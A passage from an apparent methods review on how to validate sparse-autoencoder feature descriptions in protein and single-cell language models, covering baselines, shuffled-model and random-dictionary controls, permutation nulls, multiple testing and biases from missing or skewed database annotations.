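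Descriptions that mention particular residues should also be tested on how well they predict the positions where a feature is active. Simon and Zou's first prompt asked for a description that would help to predict both the most active amino acids and the highest activation, but they tested only predictions of the activation. A test of positions could use details like those in the full description of feature 9047, according to which the feature is active on glycine, alanine or proline at around positions 280–450 of sugar-transferring enzymes. These three amino acids make up about a fifth of a typical protein, so the description narrows the choice to about 34 residues in that range.

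Position tests need their own baselines. Suppose a protein has 300 residues, 21 of them glycines, and a feature is active on three of the glycines. Three random guesses will find 0.03 active residues on average, while three guesses among the glycines will find 0.43. A description is more informative than "glycine" only if three guesses based on it find more than 0.43 on average. Setlur and colleagues found that simple rules about location in the sequence were significantly associated with 79% of features in layer 4, so a validator should also compare the description with such rules.

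Agreement can differ considerably between whole proteins and residues. In layer 2, Setlur and colleagues found significant InterPro labels for 56% of features when scoring whole proteins, but for only 42% when scoring residues. In layer 4, the figures were 57% for whole proteins and 61% for residues.

Another check is to swap descriptions between features and measure how far the score falls. Swapping a kinase feature's description with a collagen feature's will lower almost any score, so swaps between similar features are more informative. Simon and Zou describe three kinase features that are active on different parts of the region around the catalytic site. Each has an activation above 0.8 on the proteins that activate the other two most strongly. If swapping their descriptions made every statement about positions wrong, a test of positions would detect it, but the predictions for whole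 proteins might hardly change.

All of these checks concern when a feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also proposes intervention scoring, which evaluates whether the effects of changing a feature are interpretable. Simon and Zou did a small experiment of this kind, although they did not use it to score descriptions. On a single glycine, they raised three features that are active on every third residue of collagen-like sequences, where glycine recurs at that interval. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden residue three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position that was changed. The experiment therefore distinguishes features for "glycine" from features for "glycine at every third position", which a correlation over whole proteins might not do.

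### Adding structures to the evidence

In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) combined language-model descriptions with two other kinds of evidence. They expanded the database search to more than 20 annotation sources, including hierarchical codes, which can match a feature at a general or a specific level. They also aligned the local structures around the active residues of different proteins to see whether a feature picks out the same shape each time.

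Because the structural comparison doesn't require written descriptions of the proteins, Silberg and colleagues could apply it to unannotated metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA in environmental samples. Of 10,240 features, 615 (6%) consistently picked out similar structures in these proteins. The researchers used these features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to characterised ones. They also identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein structures.

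The 6% is not an estimate of how many features have a meaning, because a feature could consistently mark a chemical property or a disordered region without having a fixed shape. A shared shape is strongest as evidence for structural claims, such as the description of feature 8386. It doesn't confirm everything in a description, because proteins with similar local structures can have different functions.

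### Descriptions for every feature of ESMC

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a system of several GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an SAE. The SAE was trained on the largest model (6 billion parameters) in ESMC, a newer family of protein language models. The descriptions fall into 14 categories, the largest of which are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254).

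Complete coverage is not necessarily a good sign. The eleven categories that Hu, Cheng and colleagues list account for 16,113 features, so if each feature has one category, fewer than 2% of all features can be in another category such as "unclear". *RumiFold* reports an SAE with the same number of features, trained on ESMC activations, in which only 21.3% of active features matched a Swiss-Prot label. The SAEs are different, and a description can be correct without a matching label. Still, most of the GPT-5 descriptions probably go beyond what a residue-level database match can confirm.

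Hu, Cheng and colleagues used the features to predict enzyme classes. They trained a simple classifier on the 64 strongest features of each protein, and it assigned 78.9% of test enzymes to the correct subclass out of 161. They then looked up the descriptions of the most informative features for each broad class. The top feature for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, was described as representing the catalytic geometry in one common hydrolase fold.

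The classifier's 78.9% accuracy is evidence about the features but not about their 16,384 descriptions, which the classifier never used. The match between the top features and known biochemistry is somewhat better evidence for the descriptions, but only for a few features. Based on the hydrolase feature's published mutual information with enzyme class (0.025), knowing whether the feature is active removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. This doesn't show that the feature's description is wrong, because many hydrolases may have other folds.

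Hu, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain errors or oversimplifications and recommend expert review of the most important ones. The model card, Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, calls the descriptions "agent-generated" and gives no accuracy score for them. Biohub also uses the features to describe the 6.8 billion proteins in its ESM Atlas, so a wrong description would affect every protein that activates that feature. Publishing a held-out score beside each description would let users decide which ones to trust.

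### Naming gene sets, and declining to

For single-cell models, the language model has to give a name to a list of genes. Biologists had already tested this on lists from other sources. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave five language models the genes in a Gene Ontology term and asked each model for a name, a supporting analysis and a confidence score from 0 to 1.

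They scored each proposed name by its semantic similarity to the curated one, or how close the two phrases are in meaning. For 60% of the terms, GPT-4's name was closer to the correct term than to at least 95% of all terms in the ontology's biological process branch. For another 13%, it matched a broader concept. The often-quoted success rate of 73% counts both groups, so it includes broad names such as "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for a set about blocking the breakdown of triglycerides.

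Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues also tested the models on gene sets in which they had replaced half or all of the genes with random ones. They told the models to answer "system of unrelated proteins" if they had no confidence in a name. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the fully random sets. The other four models were often confident about random sets, including GPT-3.5, which had named the real sets about as well as GPT-4. How well a model names real sets therefore doesn't show whether it will invent a function for a random one.

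All five models are now several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the test is easy to repeat with any model. A validator can mix random gene lists, or random sets of proteins with made-up activations, in with the real features and report how often the model describes them anyway. The prompt has to let the model answer that there is no clear pattern. Simon and Zou did not give Claude that option, and told it to begin its summary with "The feature activates on".

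The ordinary enrichment test also found a significant term for 27% of the random sets and nearly all of the half-random sets. GPT-4 tended to give lower confidence for the half-random sets. On 300 gene clusters from real experiments, enrichment named 229 and GPT-4 named 135, but many of these names fitted poorly. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues measured fit as the number of genes shared by the cluster and the named function, divided by the number of genes in either. When they required a value of at least 0.2, 21 of GPT-4's names and 4 of the names from enrichment remained.

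In one cluster of 16 proteins, the most significant database term was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because three of the five genes with that term were in the cluster. GPT-4 instead proposed the regulation of a group of enzyme complexes that mark proteins for destruction, and connected all 16 proteins to them. The database term closest to this label covered eight. However, some of GPT-4's connections were speculative, so its higher count partly reflects a looser standard of evidence.

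Four scientists checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's analyses of 20 gene sets and could verify every stated fact in 88% of them. Of the other 49 sentences, 15 gave a gene the wrong function and 34 were speculation. A separate GPT-4 system added citations, and 22% of the citations did not verifiably support their sentences, judging by the papers' titles and abstracts.

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated part of this checking. The system has GPT-4 propose a name, splits the output into individual claims, looks up the genes in 18 databases and revises the claims that the databases don't support. It classified 84% of 15,903 claims as supported and 8% as refuted. The share of names closer to the correct one than to 90% of the alternatives rose modestly, from 74.5% to 76.9%.

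Wang and colleagues also had to guard against leakage. If a gene set comes from the Gene Ontology, looking up its genes there reveals the answer, so they blocked each set's source database. Databases copy from one another, though, so the answer may still be available in another one. The language model may also have seen the answer in its training data. The evaluation used a 2023 Gene Ontology release and a version of GPT-4 with training data up to September 2021, but many of the terms in that release are much older.

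Checking a description against databases can show that it is true of a feature's top genes, but not that it explains the feature. "Involved in protein production" might be true of all 20 top genes and of hundreds of others on which the feature is inactive. The describe-then-predict procedure can test whether the description explains the feature if the validator hides half of the top genes while the model writes the description. The model then has to use the description to pick the hidden genes from a list that also contains genes with similar expression on which the feature is inactive.

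## Baselines and controls

A feature can match an annotation for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. For example, the dictionary may be so large that some feature was bound to match by chance, or the label may follow from the amino acid alone. The controls below each test one such explanation and are listed in the order a validator would usually run them.

| Control | Question it answers |
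|---|---|
| The model's neurons | Would the model's own coordinates match the labels as well? |
| The same SAE on a model with shuffled or untrained weights | Do the features come from the data and the architecture, without any learning by the model? |
| An untrained dictionary on the trained model | Would any large set of sparse directions match as many labels? |
| Simple predictors | Does the label follow from amino-acid identity, position, composition or a short motif? |
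| A linear probe | If the best feature scores low, does the layer lack the information? |
| Permuted labels | Could the match be chance? |

### Neurons

The neuron comparison takes the least compute because it requires no training. Simon and Zou passed the scaled neuron values through an SAE with one feature per neuron and an identity matrix in place of learned weights, so all later steps were the same for neurons and features. The review *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309 features for an SAE analysis of ESM-2, a count that may be a revision of the preprint's 2,548.

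The comparison favours the SAE, which has 32 times as many candidates. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), which compares models of tissue images, handles a similar imbalance by clustering each model's features into the same number of groups before scoring. A simpler option for proteins is to draw 320 SAE features at random, count the concepts they cover, and repeat many times. This puts the SAE at a disadvantage because its concepts are spread over all 10,240 features. The counts for the sample and the full dictionary therefore give a range.

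### Shuffled and untrained models

Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias vector of ESM-2, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They then trained new SAEs on the shuffled model and scored them the same way, except that they tried 6 settings per layer instead of 20. No feature matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, but hundreds were strongly associated with single amino acids. Trying fewer settings can't plausibly explain the drop from thousands of matches to none.

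An SAE can recover amino-acid features even from a network with shuffled weights, because each amino acid enters the network as its own vector, so glycine and alanine still produce different activations. A study that counted "glycine" as a discovered concept would be crediting the model for information already in its input.

The same control is less reassuring in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on randomised versions of them. They drew all the weights of some versions from a normal distribution with the original mean and variance, kept the trained token embeddings in others, and also used the models as they were before training.

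For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and then used those descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. The AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and randomised models, although the two were easier to tell apart at the smallest sizes. Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's embedding with new noise at every occurrence. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern.

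The randomised models probably scored well because their features were simple, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in randomised models it tended to stay low, with many features active on only one or a few tokens.

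This may also explain why ESM-2 gave such a clear result. Its tokens are amino acids, and a feature that only detects glycine scores poorly against labels such as "zinc finger". ESM-2 is also small, like the Pythia models for which the control worked best. But neither point applies to written descriptions of protein features, because "activates on glycine" is easy to confirm. Validators who report description scores should also compute them for a shuffled model, and measure how each feature's activation is spread over the 20 amino acids.

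Shuffling or resampling the trained weights is a stricter control than using a model at initialisation, because in Heap and colleagues' tests, models with resampled weights resembled the trained ones more closely.

### Untrained dictionaries

One control keeps the trained model but replaces the SAE with random directions. These random features are still computed from activations that contain biological information, so some of them can match a label.

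*RumiFold* labels a feature only if it outscores an equally large untrained dictionary at predicting the concept in held-out proteins. In the final model, 13.7% of the active features pass, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary. If trained features passed by chance at the same rate as random ones, about one labelled feature in twelve would be spurious. The labelled features include one for histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) and one for cysteines in disulfide bonds (F1 0.75). *RumiFold* calls the scores lower bounds because a missing Swiss-Prot annotation counts as a negative, and notes that none of these features was ablated or added.

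The random dictionary should be as sparse as the SAE, and matching the mean number of active features per input is not enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the two had nearly the same mean, about 125, but the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its features were never active on the calibration sample. This happened because all random features shared one threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each random feature, so that it is active as often as a typical SAE feature, avoids the problem.

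A dictionary with no training at all is also easy to beat. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, designed three harder baselines in which part of the SAE stays random while the rest is trained:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and fixed, but the SAE learns when each feature should be active.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine each feature's activation pattern are random and fixed, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.
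- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

On language models, these baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for the quality of automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual features pick out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. Accurate reconstruction also did not guarantee meaningful features. On artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

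These baselines are only partly random, though. With a frozen decoder, the SAE can still learn meaningful activation patterns, and F1 scores depend only on those patterns. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point. The gaps may therefore be small partly because the baselines learned real features. For annotation scores, the frozen encoder is close to an untrained dictionary with well-chosen thresholds, and the frozen decoder is a harder test. *RumiFold*'s gap between 13.7% and 1.1% might be much smaller against a frozen decoder.

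### Simple predictors

Some labels are easy to predict without a neural network, so a validator should score simple rules on the same labels and proteins as the features. Suppose 40% of the cysteines in a test set form annotated disulfide bonds. A rule that predicts a bond at every cysteine would have a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57, which would pass InterPLM's cutoff of 0.5. *RumiFold*'s score of 0.75 for disulfide-bonded cysteines is more informative when compared with a baseline like this than with zero.

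The shuffled ESM-2 had many features for single amino acids, but none of its features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests that amino-acid identity alone probably explains few of Simon and Zou's matches.

How well a simple rule scores depends on the test set. Signal peptides are short stretches at the start of a protein that direct it out of the cell. If 15% of the test proteins have a signal peptide of 22 residues, a rule that labels the first 20 residues of every protein as signal peptide has an F1 of 0.26. If the test set consists mostly of secreted proteins and 80% have one, the same rule scores 0.85, and a feature with an F1 of 0.8 would do worse than the rule.

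Researchers can also test how well simple rules predict the feature itself, which shows whether a complicated description is necessary. Setlur and colleagues tested 22 rules about position, such as "the last ten residues" or "the middle third of the sequence". They also ran MEME, a standard program for finding motifs, on 15-residue windows around a feature's strongest activations, and measured how well the best motif predicted where the feature was active. If a five-residue motif predicts a feature almost perfectly, there is little reason to describe the feature as a detector of an enzyme's function.

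### Linear probes

The other controls set a score that a feature should exceed, while a linear probe, like the one Jedryszek and colleagues used on Boltz-1, estimates how well the concept can be predicted from the layer. If the probe scores as low as the best feature, the layer may not represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier can use.

A probe also needs a baseline, because it can learn any label that follows from the amino acids. Training the same probe on a shuffled model shows how much of the probe's score comes from the input.

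*RumiFold* also compares a version of its model trained only to fold proteins with the ESM-C activations that the model receives as input. With the same kind of probe on 17 residue-labelling tasks, the folding model did better than the input on 8 and worse on 2, with no clear difference on the other 7. However, the input had a larger share of labelled SAE features, at 21.3% compared with 13.6% for the main model before it was trained on Gene Ontology terms. The share of labelled features is therefore a poor measure of how much information a layer contains.

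### Permuted labels and runs of residues

Repeatedly shuffling either the labels or the activations and recomputing the score gives an estimate of the scores expected by chance. Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times, which keeps the number of active residues the same but removes their alignment with the annotation.

Shuffling residues independently makes the test too lenient, because both domains and activations tend to come in runs. Suppose a protein has 300 residues, with a domain at residues 101–150, and a feature is active on 20 consecutive residues that all lie inside the domain. The chance of this result depends heavily on the null model:

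| Null model | Chance that all 20 active residues fall inside the domain |
|---|---|
| Shuffle residues independently | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Move the whole run to a random position | 31/300, or about 0.10 |

The independent shuffle treats a run of 20 activations as 20 independent events, when it is a single event. The second null model is a circular shift, which moves all activations along the protein by the same random distance and wraps any that pass the end back to the start. It preserves the lengths of the runs and the gaps between them. Jedryszek and colleagues used a shift of this kind for Boltz-1.

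Real features can still reach significance when tested against circular shifts. If a random shift has about a 1 in 10 chance of placing a feature entirely inside the domain in one protein, the chance of this happening in all of ten such proteins is about 10⁻¹⁰, provided the proteins are independent (close relatives are not).

But shifting the activations also removes any link to position. A feature that is active at the start of every protein will beat this null model on signal peptides, even if it is equally active in proteins without them. Exchanging activation patterns between proteins of similar length preserves position and tests whether the feature is active in the right proteins.

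Block resampling works better for long sequences such as chromosomes, whose properties can change from one region to the next. This method cuts the activations into blocks and shuffles the order of the blocks. The blocks need to be longer than the typical run, because short blocks break up the runs, as independent shuffling does. For introns of 3,000 bases, blocks of 100 bases would be far too short.

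Setlur and colleagues' geometric results are probably less statistically significant than they appear. They describe each residue by the backbone shape of a 21-residue window. Windows for adjacent residues share 20 residues, so their predictions tend to be similar. If the feature's activations also come in runs of adjacent residues, an independent shuffle will make chance agreement look less likely than it is.

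Their main test trains a classifier once and then shuffles the active residues, so it doesn't account for the classifier's ability to fit noise. When they retrained the classifier after each shuffle in layer 4, the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%. The retrained test uses the same shuffle, though, so it doesn't address the separate problem of runs.

Independent shuffling is appropriate for testing whether activations cluster at all. For this test, Simon and Zou measured the average activation within two sequence positions of each protein's most strongly activated residue, and within 6 ångströms of it in the folded structure. They then compared both averages with those after random shuffling.

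### Searching millions of pairs

InterPLM compares 10,240 features with 433 concepts, which gives about 4.4 million pairs. Even with a perfect null model, about 4,400 unrelated pairs would have a p-value below 0.001 by chance. Someone who looks only at the best pairs will therefore find many matches that seem convincing, even if the features and concepts are unrelated.

**Separate data for selection and reporting.** Simon and Zou picked one feature per concept before using their test set, so they made only 433 comparisons on it. At p < 0.001, fewer than one unrelated pair should pass. This works only if every choice, including the threshold, uses only the validation set. The split doesn't remove confounders, since a feature that detects cysteines will do so in both sets. Only a homology-clustered split can rule out matches that depend on related proteins.

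**A null distribution for the best score.** If all the data are needed for the search, one can repeat the whole search on permuted labels. For each concept, one shifts the labels, scores all 10,240 features at every threshold, and records only the highest F1. After 1,000 repetitions, the best score on the original labels should exceed at least 950 of the recorded scores. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses a test of this kind for language models, comparing the observed maximum over features with a null distribution of maxima. The comparison remains valid even if a different feature scores highest in each repetition.

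**False discovery control.** The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs enough permutations to produce small p-values. With 100 permutations, the smallest p-value under the usual formula is 1/101, or about 0.01. Setlur and colleagues tested 10,240 features at a false discovery rate of 5%, so features with this p-value count as significant only if at least 2,028 features reach it. If only 500 features followed the backbone's shape, the test would probably have detected none of them. It can therefore detect broad effects but can't confirm a small group of features. Using 10,000 permutations would lower the minimum from 2,028 features to 21.

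**Knockoffs.** Correlated features cause another problem. If one feature detects zinc fingers and another is active on many of the same proteins for a different reason, both can be significantly associated with the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method designed for such cases. It creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then receives the features and their knockoffs together. If β_j is the classifier's weight for feature j and β̃_j its weight for the knockoff, the score is

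$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method accepts all features with a score of at least τ, the smallest value for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

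where q is the chosen false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar used this method to find features related to the sentiment of film reviews in a small Pythia model. Of the 512 features with the highest average activation, 129 passed at q = 0.1. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative scores.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when a similar feature already supplies the same information or when the dataset is too small. Enkhbayar also calls features with strongly negative scores misleading, although the method would produce some such scores by chance.

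Enkhbayar generated knockoff copies from a normal distribution, which would fit protein features poorly because SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative. Keeping only the most active features would also exclude rarely active ones, including many of the best detectors of specific protein families. The knockoff guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that generates the copies, so a validator should first test the procedure on labels unrelated to any feature.

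### Significance and predictive strength

A p-value measures how hard a result is to explain by chance, but it is a poor measure of how well an annotation describes a feature. Suppose a dataset has 150,000 residues, a feature is active on 1,500 of them, and an annotation covers 15,000. By chance, about 150 active residues would have the annotation. If 195 do, the excess is almost four standard deviations, but the precision is 0.13, the recall 0.013 and the F1 0.02.

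Setlur and colleagues' results show that the difference can be large. The first four rows of the table give the share of features with a significant link to each kind of annotation. The last two rows combine this share with the average precision on separate test proteins, where a random classifier would score about 0.01.

| Share of all features | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the sequence | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
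| Short sequence motif | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| InterPro label on residues | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Local backbone geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Geometry, with average precision above 0.3 | 4.1% | 17.0% | 7.7% |
| Geometry, with average precision above 0.6 | 1.3% | 5.6% | 1.5% |

Layer 6 has the highest share of features significantly linked to geometry, at 94.5%, but fewer than one in twelve of its features have an average precision above 0.3. In layer 4, the share above 0.3 is more than twice as high. A study that reported only significance would therefore rank layer 6 above layer 4, which is the wrong order for predicting where features are active.

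The rows for position and motifs also weaken the claim that 94.5% of features are about geometry. In layer 6, simple position rules are significant for 71% of features and motifs for 77%, so many features must be linked to several kinds of annotation. To measure what geometry adds, researchers could train one classifier on position and sequence and another on position, sequence and geometry, then compare their average precision on test proteins.

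### Features that pass every null test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether features that clearly beat null models also have the effects their labels suggest. It uses SAEs trained on Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. A feature's label is the next token most over-represented where the feature is active, and the feature passes if that token is more than four times as common there as elsewhere in the text.

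The test rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions, scrambled features and features that were almost never active. The researchers then subtracted the contribution of each of the 600 most strongly enriched real features from the model's activations. If a label describes what its feature does, removing the feature should harm predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could evaluate, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had other labels.

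Enrichment is evidence about a feature's effect, since 45% is far above 0.5%. But more than half of the features with a strong, statistically sound label did not show the expected effect when removed. The share that did ranged from 24% to 58% across the four combinations of model and layer.

A failed ablation doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the ablation test can miss real effects. Applying the test to directions constructed to influence a chosen token measures how often this happens. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the enriched features passed. In the larger model, removing the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so failures there are hard to interpret. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the features, which suggests that some can influence a prediction even though the model doesn't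 depend on them.

The study's protein example tested linear maps between the activations of ESM-2 models or layers, not SAE features. It accepted a map if the map predicted the activations well or if the two sets of activations had a high similarity score (linear CKA). This score does not depend on the map, so it stays the same even if a random rotation ruins the map. This procedure accepted 12 of 15 null maps. A second test changed the activations in one model, transferred the change through the map, and checked whether both models' predictions changed in the same way. Also requiring maps to pass this test eliminated all 15 null maps and kept all six correct ones.

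## Missing annotations and the bias toward well-studied genes

The controls described so far all treat the labels as correct. But a database lists only what curators have recorded, and a protein without a recorded zinc finger may still have one. *Phylogenetic Profiling*, a study of function prediction, uses the term "open-world assumption" for the principle that a missing annotation is not evidence that the function is absent. The usual way of computing precision relies on the opposite assumption, because it counts every active position without a label as an error.

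### What missing labels do to a score

Suppose a feature has a true precision P and a true recall R for some property, and curators have recorded a share c of the sites that have it. If the recorded sites are a random sample, only a share c of the feature's correct activations carry the label, so the measured precision is cP. Recall stays the same on average, because the feature finds the same share of recorded sites as of all sites. The measured F1 is then

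$$F_1^{\text{measured}} = \frac{2\,cP\,R}{cP + R}$$

The table shows the effect for a feature with 1,000 activations, 900 of them correct.

| | All sites recorded | 60% of sites recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled sites** | 1,125 | 675 |
| **Activations on labelled sites** | 900 | 540 |
| **Precision** | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| **Recall** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **F1** | 0.85 | 0.64 |

If curators have recorded a fraction c of the true sites, even a feature that detects every site without error can't have an F1 score above 2c/(1+c). When c is less than a third, this limit is below 0.5, so the feature falls short of InterPLM's cutoff.

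Missing labels also favor stricter thresholds, because they lower measured precision but not recall. A threshold with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has the same true F1 as one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. If only half of the sites are recorded, the measured F1 is 0.51 for the first threshold and 0.45 for the second.

Missing annotations hardly change AUROC, for the same reason that false positives hardly change it. If 1% of positions have the property and curators have recorded 60% of them, the unrecorded sites make up only 0.4% of the unlabelled positions, and an AUROC of 0.95 falls to about 0.948.

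One could divide the measured precision by c if c were known, but it rarely is, and its value depends on what counts as a label. *Objective*, an article on the biochemical function of microbial genes, reports an experimentally determined function for only 0.4% of 3.3 million genes. Another 76% had a computed annotation, and 24% had no known or predicted function. *Mining GO Annotations for Improving Annotation Consistency* estimates that 64% of UniProtKB proteins are incompletely annotated, but this can't be converted into c, because a protein counts as incomplete whether it lacks one label or ten.

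### Which genes get studied

The formula assumes that curators miss sites at random, but curators work from the literature, and biologists strongly prefer to study some genes over others. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that the 16% of human genes already reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Some of this attention is deserved, because the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be sensitive to loss-of-function mutations or to have been identified in genetic studies of human traits. However, the most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied.

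Well-studied genes tend to have more annotations. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly annotations are distributed among genes. The coefficient is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. It was higher for experimental protein structures (0.68) and for a collection of short notes on gene function (0.79). Haynes and colleagues attribute the inequality to a cycle in which researchers run an enrichment test on a list of genes, follow up the genes with familiar terms, and so add more annotations to them.

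More recently, inequality in annotation across proteins has plateaued. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi et al., 2025) counted only experimental annotations and found Gini coefficients between 0.4 and 0.65 throughout 2013–2022, depending on the measure. For 36% of the proteins with an experimentally determined molecular function, the only such annotation was "protein binding", which gives almost no information about what the protein does.

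A few large experiments supply many of the labels. Schnoes, Ream and colleagues found in *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function* (2013) that 108 of 76,137 articles (0.14%) supplied annotations for 25% of the experimentally annotated proteins. Each covered at least 100 proteins, usually with a single technique. Of the terms they contributed, 57% described a protein's location in the cell and only 5% described its molecular function, compared with 22–26% in smaller studies. About 35% of the human proteins with experimental annotations had them only from large experiments. The value of c therefore differs between labels as well as between genes, so a protein may be labelled as nuclear but have no label for the reaction it catalyses.

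Understudied genes also tend to be evolutionarily younger, less constrained by selection, and active at lower levels in fewer tissues than well-studied ones, according to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, describe poorly studied cancer genes as "not missing at random" and warn that enrichment analysis will probably overlook them. Experiments do detect such genes, but *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that much of the loss occurs later, when authors summarise their results and choose which genes to write about.

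### Genes that match almost any term

Heavily annotated genes distort association tests in the other direction, by producing matches too easily. In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) ranked genes roughly by how many Gene Ontology terms each carried, then used this single ranking to predict the members of 10,127 terms, with a mean AUROC of 0.90. They point out that the test is circular, since the ranking comes from the annotations it predicts. But it shows how well a method can score without any information specific to a term.

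Real data contain weaker versions of the same ranking. In a network of protein interactions, the established prediction method GeneMANIA had an AUROC of 0.70 for Gene Ontology terms. Ranking proteins by their number of partners, regardless of who those partners were, gave 0.63, which is about two thirds of GeneMANIA's gain over chance. In the 2012 opinion piece *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues call such predictions correct but generic, because a gene with many functions is more likely to have any given function.

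Stoeger and colleagues found that RNA abundance in several tissues was among the best predictors of how often researchers publish on a gene. A feature of a single-cell model that only tracks expression level could therefore select well-studied genes and, as a result, show significant enrichment for annotation terms.

In the earlier example, 100 of 2,000 background genes carry a term, and a list of 20 genes that contains five of them has a p-value of 0.002. If the feature favours genes that are three times as likely as average to carry any term, a list of 20 such genes has a 17% chance of containing at least five with this term, even if the feature is otherwise unrelated to it. A validator can check for this by comparing the list with random lists of genes that have similar numbers of annotations. This correction is separate from choosing the right background set. For features scored by AUROC,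 ranking genes by their number of annotations is a useful baseline.

### How famous families get the labels

Incomplete annotation can put two equally good features on opposite sides of a cutoff. Suppose both have a true precision of 0.9 and a true recall of 0.8. One detects a domain in a family that curators have annotated almost completely (c = 0.95), and the other detects a domain in a neglected family (c = 0.2). The first has a measured F1 of 0.83 and the second 0.29. In a catalogue with an F1 cutoff of 0.5, the first would get a name and the second would be listed as uninterpretable.

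Simon and Zou dropped concepts with too few labels, so their list would omit a common property that curators have rarely recorded. More than 80% of the features have no Swiss-Prot label. These therefore include both features that represent nothing recognisable and features for things that nobody has annotated, in unknown proportions.

When labels are missing at random, a score can only be too low. When they are missing more often for some groups of proteins than for others, the score can also be too high. Suppose 1,000 proteins have a certain site, 600 from animals and 400 from bacteria, and curators have annotated the site only in the animal proteins. One feature detects 90% of the animal sites and none of the bacterial ones, and another detects 90% of both. Neither feature is active anywhere else.

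| | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Animal sites only** | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **All sites** | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The measured scores rank the two features in the wrong order. Correcting both scores with the same value of c would not fix this, because the annotations are missing where the features differ.

The problem gets worse when researchers optimise for the labels. *ProtSAE* trains some of its features directly on annotations coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent. When a protein's label is missing, training pushes the feature to stay inactive on that protein, and a test against the same database counts this as correct. Choosing among finished SAEs by their agreement with Swiss-Prot, as Simon and Zou did, has a milder version of the same problem. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* argues similarly that tuning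 a model to an incomplete benchmark for genetic variants may hide real findings.

### Wrong labels

Some existing labels are wrong. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 sequences annotated with the functions of 37 well-understood enzyme families. A sequence passed if it matched the known patterns of its superfamily and family, contained the residues needed for the reaction, and scored well enough against a curated model of the family.

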